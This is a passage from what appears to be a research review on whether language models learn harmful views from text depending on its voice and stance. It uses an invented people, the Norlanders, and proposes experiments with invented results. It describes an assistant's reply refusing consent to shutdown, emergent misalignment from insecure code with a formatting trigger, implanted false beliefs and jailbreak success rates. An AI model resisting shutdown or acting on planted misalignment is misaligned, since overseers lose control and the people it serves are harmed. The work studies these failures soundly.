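Users also supply harmful text and ask for routine work on it. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested how nine models respond to such requests. They had an uncensored model write harmful passages in ten categories, including hate, violence and self-harm, and kept 1,357 that OpenAI's moderation system flagged. They combined each passage with nine tasks, such as translating it or writing a story from it, and used the same system to judge the replies. They also scored how closely each harmful reply followed the supplied passage, from 1 to 5.

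| Task | Harmful replies, average of nine models | How closely harmful replies followed the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Translate it | 51.2% | 4.9 |
| Summarise it | 40.0% | 5.0 |
| Explain it | 35.2% | 4.9 |
| Write a story from it | 32.5% | 4.8 |
| Write something new in its style | 9.5% | 3.0 |
| Write new posts on its topic | 7.1% | 3.2 |

Across all tasks, 35.5% of replies from GPT-5.2 and 38.9% from Gemini 3 Pro were harmful, compared with 4.3% from the small Llama 3 model. Models produced the fewest harmful replies in the hate category. The average hateful passage led to a harmful reply in 0.9 of the nine tasks, and the average passage of graphic violence in 4.8.

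Chu and colleagues treat a faithful translation of harmful material as a failure. They cite a professional code that requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest, such as texts on making weapons. The argument is persuasive for bomb instructions, which are equally dangerous in any language and whoever reads them, but much weaker for propaganda. A court, a historian or a journalist may need an accurate translation of Hale's speech, and a translator who softened it would mislead them. The moderation system judged the text of each reply, so a faithful translation of a hateful speech would count as harmful even if the user wanted it as evidence.

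For the same reason, the high rate for translation is weak evidence about a model's own attitude. The overall rate was 35.5% for GPT-5.2 and 21.7% for the older GPT-4 Turbo, which Chu and colleagues present as a decline in safety. Part of the difference could arise because the newer model carries out legitimate tasks more faithfully.

The tasks that required new text are more informative, because the model had to supply most of the content. Most models seldom produced harmful text in these tasks, but when asked to write in the passage's style, Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful replies 41.4% of the time, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.2. Gemini's harmful replies followed the supplied passage only loosely, scoring 1.8 out of 5, so much of the harmful content was its own. But a user had asked for the text and supplied a harmful example, so this result does not show what Gemini would write unprompted.

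## Whether larger models are more sensitive to stance

When models had to explain satire, those with 7 or 8 billion parameters often restated the jokes as fact, while a leading model explained nearly all of them. Many of the training experiments also used fairly small models. If sensitivity to stance grows with size, those experiments may misjudge how a critical frame would work in the largest ones. Three abilities could grow:

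- Recognising stance: the model reads a rebuttal and can tell that the critic rejects the accusation against the Norlanders.
- Learning by stance: hostile posts change the model's own view of Norlanders more than rebuttals do.
- Acting on descriptions: after training on a profile that says Councillor Hale turns away Norlander tenants, the model marks down their applications itself.

If larger models recognize stance better and learn more from it, critical frames would be more effective. But if larger models are also more likely to act on descriptions, they could be more likely to imitate reported harm, because a critic who condemns Hale's conduct also has to describe it.

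### Recognising stance in a passage

Gligorić and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 was far more likely to mistake a rebuttal for the harmful statement it answered, and far less likely to make the opposite mistake. The last column combines the two error rates into a measure of how well each model separates the two kinds of text, regardless of how readily it labels text harmful. The measure is the distance between the two kinds in standard deviations, assuming the model's scores for each kind follow a bell curve.

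| Subject and model | Rebuttals taken for uses | Harmful statements taken for mentions | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, GPT-3.5 | 6.8% | 20.0% | 2.3 |
| Hate, GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.4% | 2.5 |
| Misinformation, GPT-3.5 | 8.1% | 49.8% | 1.4 |
| Misinformation, GPT-4 | 23.4% | 3.9% | 2.5 |

GPT-4 was more suspicious than GPT-3.5, but it was also much better at telling use from mention in misinformation. Its improvement on hate speech was too small to distinguish from chance. When judging whether a text was itself harmful, GPT-4 wrongly flagged fewer rebuttals, 8.9% against 11.1% for hate speech and 10.2% against 22.1% for misinformation.

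Size may not explain the suspicion at all. An older variant of GPT-3.5, without the same post-training, mistook 18.0% of the rebuttals to hate for uses of it, nearly as many as GPT-4. Newer evidence is also mixed. In the 2026 study of information discernment, larger models were better at judging claims but not at weighing sources.

### Learning differently from different voices

Recognising stance doesn't guarantee that a model learns by it, as the disclaimer experiments in *Believe It or Not* showed with a 70-billion-parameter model.

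The best evidence that source affects learning more in larger models comes from the experiment that used random tags to mark definitions as reliable or unreliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated it on Pythia models of several sizes. The preference for the reliable tag became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. On a harder set of questions about films, books and other creative works, only the largest of their GPT-Neo models showed this preference.

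They expected this, because the experiment depends on facts a model has already learned. A model can detect that a definition naming Socrates conflicts with an answer placing the person in the UK only if it has learned where Socrates lived. When they removed this need by linking code names to numbers and asking whether a number appeared in a list, a network with only 19 million parameters (not counting its word embeddings) learned a weak version of the preference. Size may therefore help mainly because larger models have learned more facts against which to check a source. A large model that has learned nothing about Norlanders might be no better than a small one at discounting Hale.

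Berglund and colleagues found a similar preference in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of the same chatbots, and other training text showed which outlet was right about some of them. When one outlet was right 75% of the time, the model repeated that outlet's version for 92% of the chatbots whose descriptions had not been confirmed. The researchers tested only this model size, and only whether the model could recall the descriptions. Early attempts to make it act on the more reliable outlet's version were inconclusive.

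Wu and colleagues trained ten models on beliefs about the self, covering the widest range of sizes in one design. The table gives the spread of the trained belief in percentage points.

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16.9 (3B) | 22.0 (8B) | 23.9 (70B) |
| Qwen3 | 14.4 (1.7B) | 19.2 (8B) | 19.4 (14B) |
| Qwen3.5 | 20.8 (9B) | | 19.4 (27B) |
| Gemma 4 | 18.9 (E4B) | | 23.1 (31B) |

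The spread grows up to about 8 billion parameters and then mostly levels off, except in Gemma. The estimate for the largest Llama model is very uncertain, with a range of 15.7 to 32.0. These figures come from sentences the models produced as their own replies, so they measure how strongly a model learns from its own voice. Wu and colleagues compared that voice with Sam's in only three models, all with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and these are too similar in size to show a trend.

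Minder and colleagues inserted first-person reflections into pretraining documents and found that, on some tests, these helped much more at larger scale. They compared models of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens with models of 3 billion trained on 500 billion. On the risky moral dilemmas, the advantage over untreated models grew from about 2 points to 18, and the advantage over models that received the reflections only at the end of pretraining grew from about 4 points to 19. On their constitution test, the advantage over the models that received the reflections late grew from about 7 points to 14 on the harder questions but hardly changed on the full test. The advantage in resisting jailbreaks showed no similar growth.

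Testing only the smaller models would have suggested that the reflections had almost no effect on the dilemmas. The effect was larger in the larger models, but they had 1.8 times as many parameters and five times as much training text, which presumably included about five times as many reflections. The increase could come from the additional training on text in the reflective voice, and a larger model trained on the same amount of text might not show it.

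### Acting on descriptions

The main evidence that larger models turn descriptions into behaviour more readily comes from Berglund and colleagues' experiments with invented chatbots. Accuracy rose with size in both GPT-3 and LLaMA-1, with five prompts and on a second set of tasks. Part of the rise is unrelated to remembering descriptions, since smaller models were also worse at the tasks even when the description was in the prompt. But when a model had to combine two documents to work out which chatbot it was, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored highest, ahead of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model.

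A harder test uses descriptions that conflict with the examples. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) fine-tuned models on short profiles of teachers. In one version, 80% of the teachers from European countries were men. The training text also stated that nearly all teachers in another European country, such as Italy, were women, but included no profiles from that country. Meinke and Evans then measured how much the statement changed the model's prediction for an Italian teacher.

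They measured the shift in log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the described gender. The last column shows the probability each shift would produce in a model that would otherwise have followed the examples and assigned 20%.

| Model | Shift in log-odds | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 0.4B | 0.31 | 25% |
| GPT-3, 1.3B | 0.18 | 23% |
| GPT-3, 6.7B | 0.36 | 26% |
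| GPT-3, 175B | 0.52 | 30% |
| Llama-2, 7B | 1.46 | 52% |
| Llama-2, 13B | 0.99 | 40% |

A model that fully believed the statement would have answered about 90%. Making GPT-3 more than four hundred times larger raised its answer only from 25% to 30%, and the larger Llama model responded less than the smaller one. Meinke and Evans had expected larger models to rely more on descriptions but found no strong evidence that they do.

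Size did seem to matter more when models could rely less on matching words. In GPT-3, when the statements used words such as "men" and "women" instead of "male" and "female", the shift grew from 0.02 in the smallest model to 0.35 in the largest. When the prompt named a country's capital instead of the country, the shift grew from 0.08 to 0.31. But when the statements named only cities and the prompt named the country, the shift barely changed with size. Larger models may therefore be better at applying a description to a differently worded case, while still giving it little weight relative to examples.

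Models can remember a description that has little effect on their choices. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false content. When asked directly, the models gave the false answer 95.8% to 100% of the time. In a game whose choices depended on the same facts, they made false choices only 1.7 to 14.4 points more often than after truthful training.

### Inferring a character from its conduct

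Emergent misalignment also tests whether size matters, because it requires a model to treat insecure code as a sign of the writer's character. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned 13 models on such code and found a correlation of 0.67 between size and loss of alignment. Models above 200 billion parameters account for most of the correlation. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, changed most, while Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed.

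*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship with size across eight open-weight models. The Gemma and Qwen models it names have between 4 and 32 billion parameters, so both results could be right if size matters mainly in much larger models. The results are harder to reconcile within the Qwen3 family. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites earlier work in which bad medical advice made the 32-billion-parameter version misaligned about 42% of the time and the 8-billion version at most 9%. In the eight-model comparison, the 8-billion version was slightly more susceptible. That comparison scored several behaviours and used different datasets, so the two studies may not have measured the same thing.

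The two most recent models in the comparison, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, generalised the least from bad examples.

Susceptibility alone doesn't show sensitivity to stance, but the experiments with educational requests are better evidence of it. Stating an educational reason for the request protected GPT-4o from misalignment but didn't protect a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which fits the idea that larger models make more use of intent. However, the Qwen model was seldom misaligned even without the stated reason, so there was little misalignment to prevent.

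### Which training texts larger models draw on

Influence functions estimate how much a particular training document contributes to a particular reply. They multiply gradients, as in the explanation of the random tags, but add a correction, H. For a document z, the estimate is

influence ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇f is the gradient of the reply's log-probability and ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the document. The matrix H accounts for how much changing the parameters in each direction would affect the model's other predictions.

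*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied the method to models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. One reply jokingly described Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada. For the smallest model, the 50 most influential texts all shared keywords with the reply, such as "Nickelback". For the largest, they included political satire, fake news and parodies of public figures. The largest model had apparently connected the joke with other texts written in the same spirit, which is part of recognising a satirical stance.

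The same ability can lead a model to learn something harmful in one voice and repeat it in another. In another reply, an assistant refused consent to being shut down. The texts that most influenced the smallest model merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". The top text for the largest model was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, is sorry that the crew cannot stay, so a fictional character's lines influenced what the assistant said about itself. Grosse and colleagues found that role-playing behaviour came mainly from examples or descriptions of similar behaviour, and they interpret it as imitation. A larger model might likewise connect Hale's speech to a polite refusal letter that shares none of its words.

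The method has serious limits. Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the pretraining text, and they used models that had only been pretrained to trace a fine-tuned assistant's replies. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly across various tasks and suggested that earlier successes depended on the cases chosen. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) argues that data influences models of different sizes consistently. If that holds for stance, experiments on small models are a better guide to large ones than Minder and colleagues' results suggest.

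### What a scaling test should plot

None of these studies varies both stance and model size at frontier scale. Comparing results across studies doesn't isolate the effect of size, because differences between model families can be larger. For example, Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters responded to descriptions almost three times as strongly as GPT-3 with 175 billion. Even models in the same family often come from different releases, so they may differ in more than size.

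A proper test would use one family, trained by one recipe on the same documents, from about 1 billion parameters to several hundred billion. It would need two series, one in which every model trains on the same number of tokens and one in which tokens rise in proportion to parameters. At each size, the researchers would train one copy on hostile posts about Norlanders and another on matched rebuttals, then ask both the same unframed questions. The share of the damage that the critical frame prevents is

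(E − C) ÷ (E − B)

where E, C and B are the rates at which the model makes the accusation after the endorsing posts, after the condemning rebuttals and before either. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Model | Before | After hostile posts | After rebuttals | Damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5% | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| Large | 5% | 65% | 35% | 50% |

In this example the large model is twice as sensitive to the frame, but rebuttals still harm it more than the small model because it learns more from everything. A plot of the last column alone would make rebuttals look safer to train on as models grow. The plot should therefore also show the rate after rebuttals, with the number of parameters on a logarithmic horizontal axis.

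Two more curves would track the other abilities. One would show how well each model distinguishes use from mention when it reads the documents. The other would show how often the model acts on a description it saw in training, divided by how often it acts on the same description in the prompt. Dividing would keep a small model's general weakness at the task from being mistaken for a failure to learn from the text.

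A partial version would take little compute. Wu and colleagues have already trained ten models on their own replies, using two workstation graphics cards, and seven of those models have not been trained on Sam's thoughts. Training the seven on his thoughts, and adding a version in which a therapist rejects each thought, would show how voice and stance interact with size up to 70 billion parameters. Each model would need several training runs, because the gap between voices in the first three was at most 6 points.

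## How to measure endorsement apart from knowledge

The scaling test relies on the rate at which a model makes the accusation against the Norlanders, but a model can produce those words for different reasons. It may be telling a user what Councillor Hale said, writing dialogue for a villain, following an instruction, or giving its own answer to a question about Norlanders. After training on framed harmful text, a model may have four things that a test has to keep apart:

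- Knowledge: it can say that the accusation exists and who makes it.
- Reproduction: it can write the accusation when a frame calls for it, as in Captain Vorse's dialogue.
- Compliance: it agrees to a harmful request, such as a leaflet urging landlords to turn Norlanders away.
- Endorsement: it asserts the accusation, or acts on it, when nothing in the prompt asks for that.

A model's outlook can change while its compliance with harmful requests stays the same, so a test of compliance can miss the change. Wu and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to three of their models, and refusal rates stayed between 94% and 100% whichever belief the models had been trained to hold.

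### Equal knowledge, different answers

One experiment by Wu and colleagues separates a disposition from knowledge unusually well. It compared versions of a model trained to sound incapable with versions trained to sound capable, using 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The training replies were reactions to everyday events and included no questions of this kind. In five pairs of versions, the share of correct answers differed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

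The researchers then added "I don't know" to the options and looked only at questions that both versions had answered correctly without it. The table gives the average probability each version assigned to "I don't know" on those questions.

| Model | Questions both got right | Incapable version | Capable version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, first run | 389 | 9.8% | 3.1% | 3.2 |
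| Llama-3.1-8B, second run | 389 | 12.1% | 4.4% | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, third run | 391 | 12.9% | 3.7% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 461 | 20.3% | 3.6% | 5.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 485 | 14.7% | 3.6% | 4.0 |

Copied wording doesn't explain the gap. "I don't know" appeared in 4 of the 343 replies written from the belief of being incapable and 5 of those written from the belief of being worthless, yet training on worthlessness had a smaller effect. In Gemma, part of the effect seems to come from general gloom, because training on the other two negative beliefs also raised the probability of "I don't know" by 6 to 7 points, compared with 12 for incapability. The researchers had predicted which belief would have the largest effect, but they added the comparison on shared correct answers after their main analysis.

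The same method would work for the Norlanders. A researcher would take two copies of a model that can both identify who accuses Norlanders and of what, then check whether the copies differ in how they treat a Norlander tenant.

### Choosing among written replies

Wu and colleagues' inventory of beliefs is a forced choice, scored by the length-normalised log-likelihood of each reply:

score(r | c) = (1 ÷ |r|) × Σₜ log p(rₜ | c, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

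Here c is the context, r is a reply and |r| is its number of tokens. We divide by length because each extra token lowers the total log probability. If one reply has four tokens with probability 0.3 each and another has eight with probability 0.4 each, the short reply has the higher total (−4.8 against −7.3) but the long reply has the higher average (−0.92 against −1.20).

This method suits base models, which may respond to a question about Norlanders with more questions but always assign a probability to each candidate reply. Its weakness is that one reply will get the highest probability even if the model would never have written any of them.

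Scoring details can also change the result. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared six Norwegian models that differed only in their training text. Two reasonable ways of scoring ranked the models in largely opposite orders, and the training text ranked first by one was ranked last by the other. The researchers recommend using several wordings of each prompt and including five solved examples. Small models did better when they scored each full answer without seeing the alternatives, while lettered options became more useful for larger models.

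The Norlander test is especially sensitive to wording. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) notes that two phrasings of the same answer can get different scores, because the probability belongs to particular tokens. A copy trained on hostile posts might choose a hostile reply because training made that phrasing more likely. One correction subtracts the reply's log-probability when the question is left out. Wu and colleagues' check with the prompt "Say something." works in much the same way. But the correction can remove too much. A model that slandered Norlanders in every context would give the slander a high probability with or without the question, so the corrected score would hide its endorsement.

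Fine-tuning can also shift choices by itself. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on neutral replies, the models chose "worthy" 14 to 24 points more often than before. A model that has not been fine-tuned is therefore not a sufficient control.

### Free answers and their judges

A researcher can instead have the model write an answer and a second model judge it. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on 144 invented situations in which a government restricts a right. Models either rated the restriction from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse) or wrote a paragraph, which GPT-4.1 placed on the same scale.

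Some models' apparent views changed with the answer format. On a subset of 20 situations, none of eleven models differed significantly from four human raters when choosing a number, but nine did when writing paragraphs. Most of those nine endorsed the restrictions more than people did. Results also varied by language, with GPT-3.5 averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi.

The judge's scores add their own uncertainty. Two people who scored 100 of the paragraphs agreed exactly on 56% and within one point on 95%, so a judge can't be expected to match human scores exactly. The researchers first tried Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, but it refused more than half the time.

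Samway and colleagues also told the models to act as staunch defenders of government authority. Gemma 3 27B averaged 2.27 without this instruction, the second-lowest score, and almost 5 with it. Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 2.4 with the instruction. The score without the instruction is the better measure of endorsement, because the score with it mostly measures willingness to play a role. Some endorsement may be sensible, as the models accepted restrictions most readily during natural disasters.

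Paired questions separate report from assertion more directly. A model that only knows the stereotype should mention theft when a user asks "What do bigots say about Norlanders?" and leave it out when the user asks "What are Norlanders like?" A badly worded prompt can make report and assertion hard to distinguish. In *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025), the debate prompts included the label "stereotyped-region expert". On the topic of terrorism, four models linked the stereotype to Arabs more than 89% of the time in widely used languages, compared with 20% for a model with no preference. The paper argues that this goes beyond recognising a stereotype, because the models also wrote detailed demeaning justifications. But the label strongly cues the stereotype, and a model could supply the details from knowledge alone. The paper suggests repeating the test with neutral labels such as "Expert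 A".

Judges can apply the same distinction within a single answer. Sutradhar and Roger did not count any answer that named the prompt as the fact's source, even in its written reasoning. By this rule, "Hale says Norlanders steal" counts as knowledge and "Norlanders tend to steal" as endorsement. When their original model went along with a false fact, its answer nearly always named the source.

Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded a model for leaving out the source, and they warn that this made their measure harder to trust. Similarly, if a developer trains a model not to slander Norlanders when asked about them, its answers to such questions are no longer good evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

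### How deep a belief goes

*Believe It or Not* tests whether implanted beliefs generalize, whether they are robust, and whether they resemble genuine knowledge inside the model. Some of the generality tests use estimates that depend on the claim only indirectly. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, the researchers asked the model to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. A similar question about Norlanders would be how much a shop in their district loses to theft each year.

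Using a claim in related tasks doesn't by itself show that a model believes it. Models that had only read a false claim in a system prompt did this too, but many gave the claim up when challenged. The researchers challenged models by telling them they had been trained on something false, asking them to find the error in a text, and having another model argue against them. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so whether the model believed the law depends on which test is used.

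### Probes of activations

A probe might avoid these disagreements by reading the model's activations, but it has to distinguish belief from role-play. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a model's default belief as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They had models answer factual questions both as that assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther, then tested whether probes could separate true answers from false ones.

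In the easier version, each answer kept the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character's prompt. In the harder version, both answers came after the character's prompt. A third test paired a correct answer that broke a formatting instruction with a wrong answer that obeyed it. The scores below, for Llama 3.3 70B, are the probability that a probe ranks a true answer above a false one, so a probe that guesses would score 0.5.

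| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Facts, including questions that demand a wrong answer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Several of the older probes had apparently learned to detect compliance with instructions. The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' probe. They designed its training data to remove that confusion, but they expect that others remain.

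These tests had known right answers, which a test of endorsement lacks. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers often cannot tell whether a model told to deceive is deceiving or playing a role, and that some prompts seem to change what the model believes. Without clear examples of endorsement and of performance, nobody can check whether a probe can distinguish them.

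Training can also change the direction a probe relies on. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the direction separating true from false in their emergently misaligned Llama had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 to the one in the original model, so they trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. The original probe, however, showed a shift at least as large as the new probes did.

*Believe It or Not* used a stricter probe, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probe detected most of the falsehoods but missed every invented event dated after the model's training data ended, and three of the five invented earlier events. Hale's accusation is about as hard for a model to contradict as those events. Even when the probe detects a falsehood, that does not prove the model disbelieves it, because the probe may be responding to quirks of synthetic documents.

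### What attack success leaves out

Attack success rates measure compliance instead of endorsement, and they are also inconsistent. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm. They then applied eight common evaluators to the same outputs. For one attack, a human annotator found success rates of 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3, while the evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. OpenAI's moderation system flagged 34 Llama-3 replies that the annotator had not counted as successes, and 32 of them were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. Flagging a refusal because it mentions a bomb is the same mistake that toxicity filters make with rebuttals.

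Wan and colleagues distinguish complying with a request from producing something that could cause harm. In one case, a model asked to write fake news invented pirates who demanded a victim's underwear. Some evaluators counted this as harmful and others as parody.

Changing the judge can reverse which model appears more vulnerable to an attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a study in which an attack succeeded on Claude Haiku 24% of the time and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40% of the time, according to a rule-based judge. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, respectively. Averaging several judges' scores may not help, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found no clear correlation between the average and human assessments.

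### The missing experiment

No study described so far has kept the harmful sentence fixed, varied voice and stance independently, and measured all four outcomes. The documents could follow this pattern:

| | Author approves | Author condemns |
|---|---|---|
| Author's own words | Norlanders are thieves. I have said so for years, and I was right. | Norlanders are thieves. I have said so for years, and I was wrong. |
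| Quoted words | "Norlanders are thieves." Hale has said so for years, and she is right. | "Norlanders are thieves." Hale has said so for years, and she is wrong. |

As in the experiment proposed for rewritten text, the sets should match in repetition, length and genre. Half the documents in each set should give the verdict before the accusation, to average out the effect of word order. A control copy of the model would train on the same number of documents about Norlander cheese and weather that contain no accusation. Researchers should invent several peoples with different alleged faults and rotate them through the sets, so that the result doesn't depend on the word "thieves".

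In the endorsement test, the model would rank pairs of rental applications that are identical except that one has a Norlander name. A model with no preference would rank the Norlander lower 50% of the time, so the rate could rise if training made the model more hostile or fall if training made it more sympathetic. All the numbers below are invented.

| Training documents | Knowledge: names the accusation | Reproduction: writes it for a villain | Compliance: writes the leaflet | Endorsement: ranks the Norlander lower |
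|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accusation | 2% | 15% | 20% | 50% |
| Own words, approving | 95% | 90% | 26% | 80% |
| Own words, condemning | 94% | 88% | 21% | 62% |
| Quoted, approving | 96% | 91% | 24% | 72% |
| Quoted, condemning | 95% | 89% | 19% | 56% |

The four accusing sets have the same effect on knowledge and reproduction but different effects on endorsement. Endorsement averages 76% after the approving documents and 59% after the condemning ones, a 17-point difference due to stance. It averages 71% after the authors' own words and 64% after quotations, a 7-point difference due to voice. Even after quotations followed by condemnation, the model is 6 points more hostile than the control.

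Other results would favour other hypotheses. The table below gives invented endorsement rates for four of them.

| Hypothesis | Own, approving | Own, condemning | Quoted, approving | Quoted, condemning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the words matter | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Only stance matters | 75% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Only voice matters | 75% | 75% | 55% | 55% |
| The model adopts the author's verdict | 75% | 40% | 75% | 40% |

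If training on a condemning set lowered a model's knowledge as well as its endorsement, the model might have learned less from that set. Wu and colleagues account for this by comparing two copies of the model only on the invented peoples whose alleged faults both copies can name.

The researchers should repeat the ranking test inside prompts that resemble the training documents, such as a thread on a landlords' forum. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat, under 0.4% of its answers to plain questions were misaligned, but the share rose to 25.0% when the system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python strings. The researchers should also test the control copy with the forum prompts, since a hostile forum may bring out hostility in any model.

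With 1,000 pairs of applications per copy, the sampling error on the 7-point voice effect would be about 1.5 points. That figure doesn't include variation between training runs, so each set of documents would need several runs.
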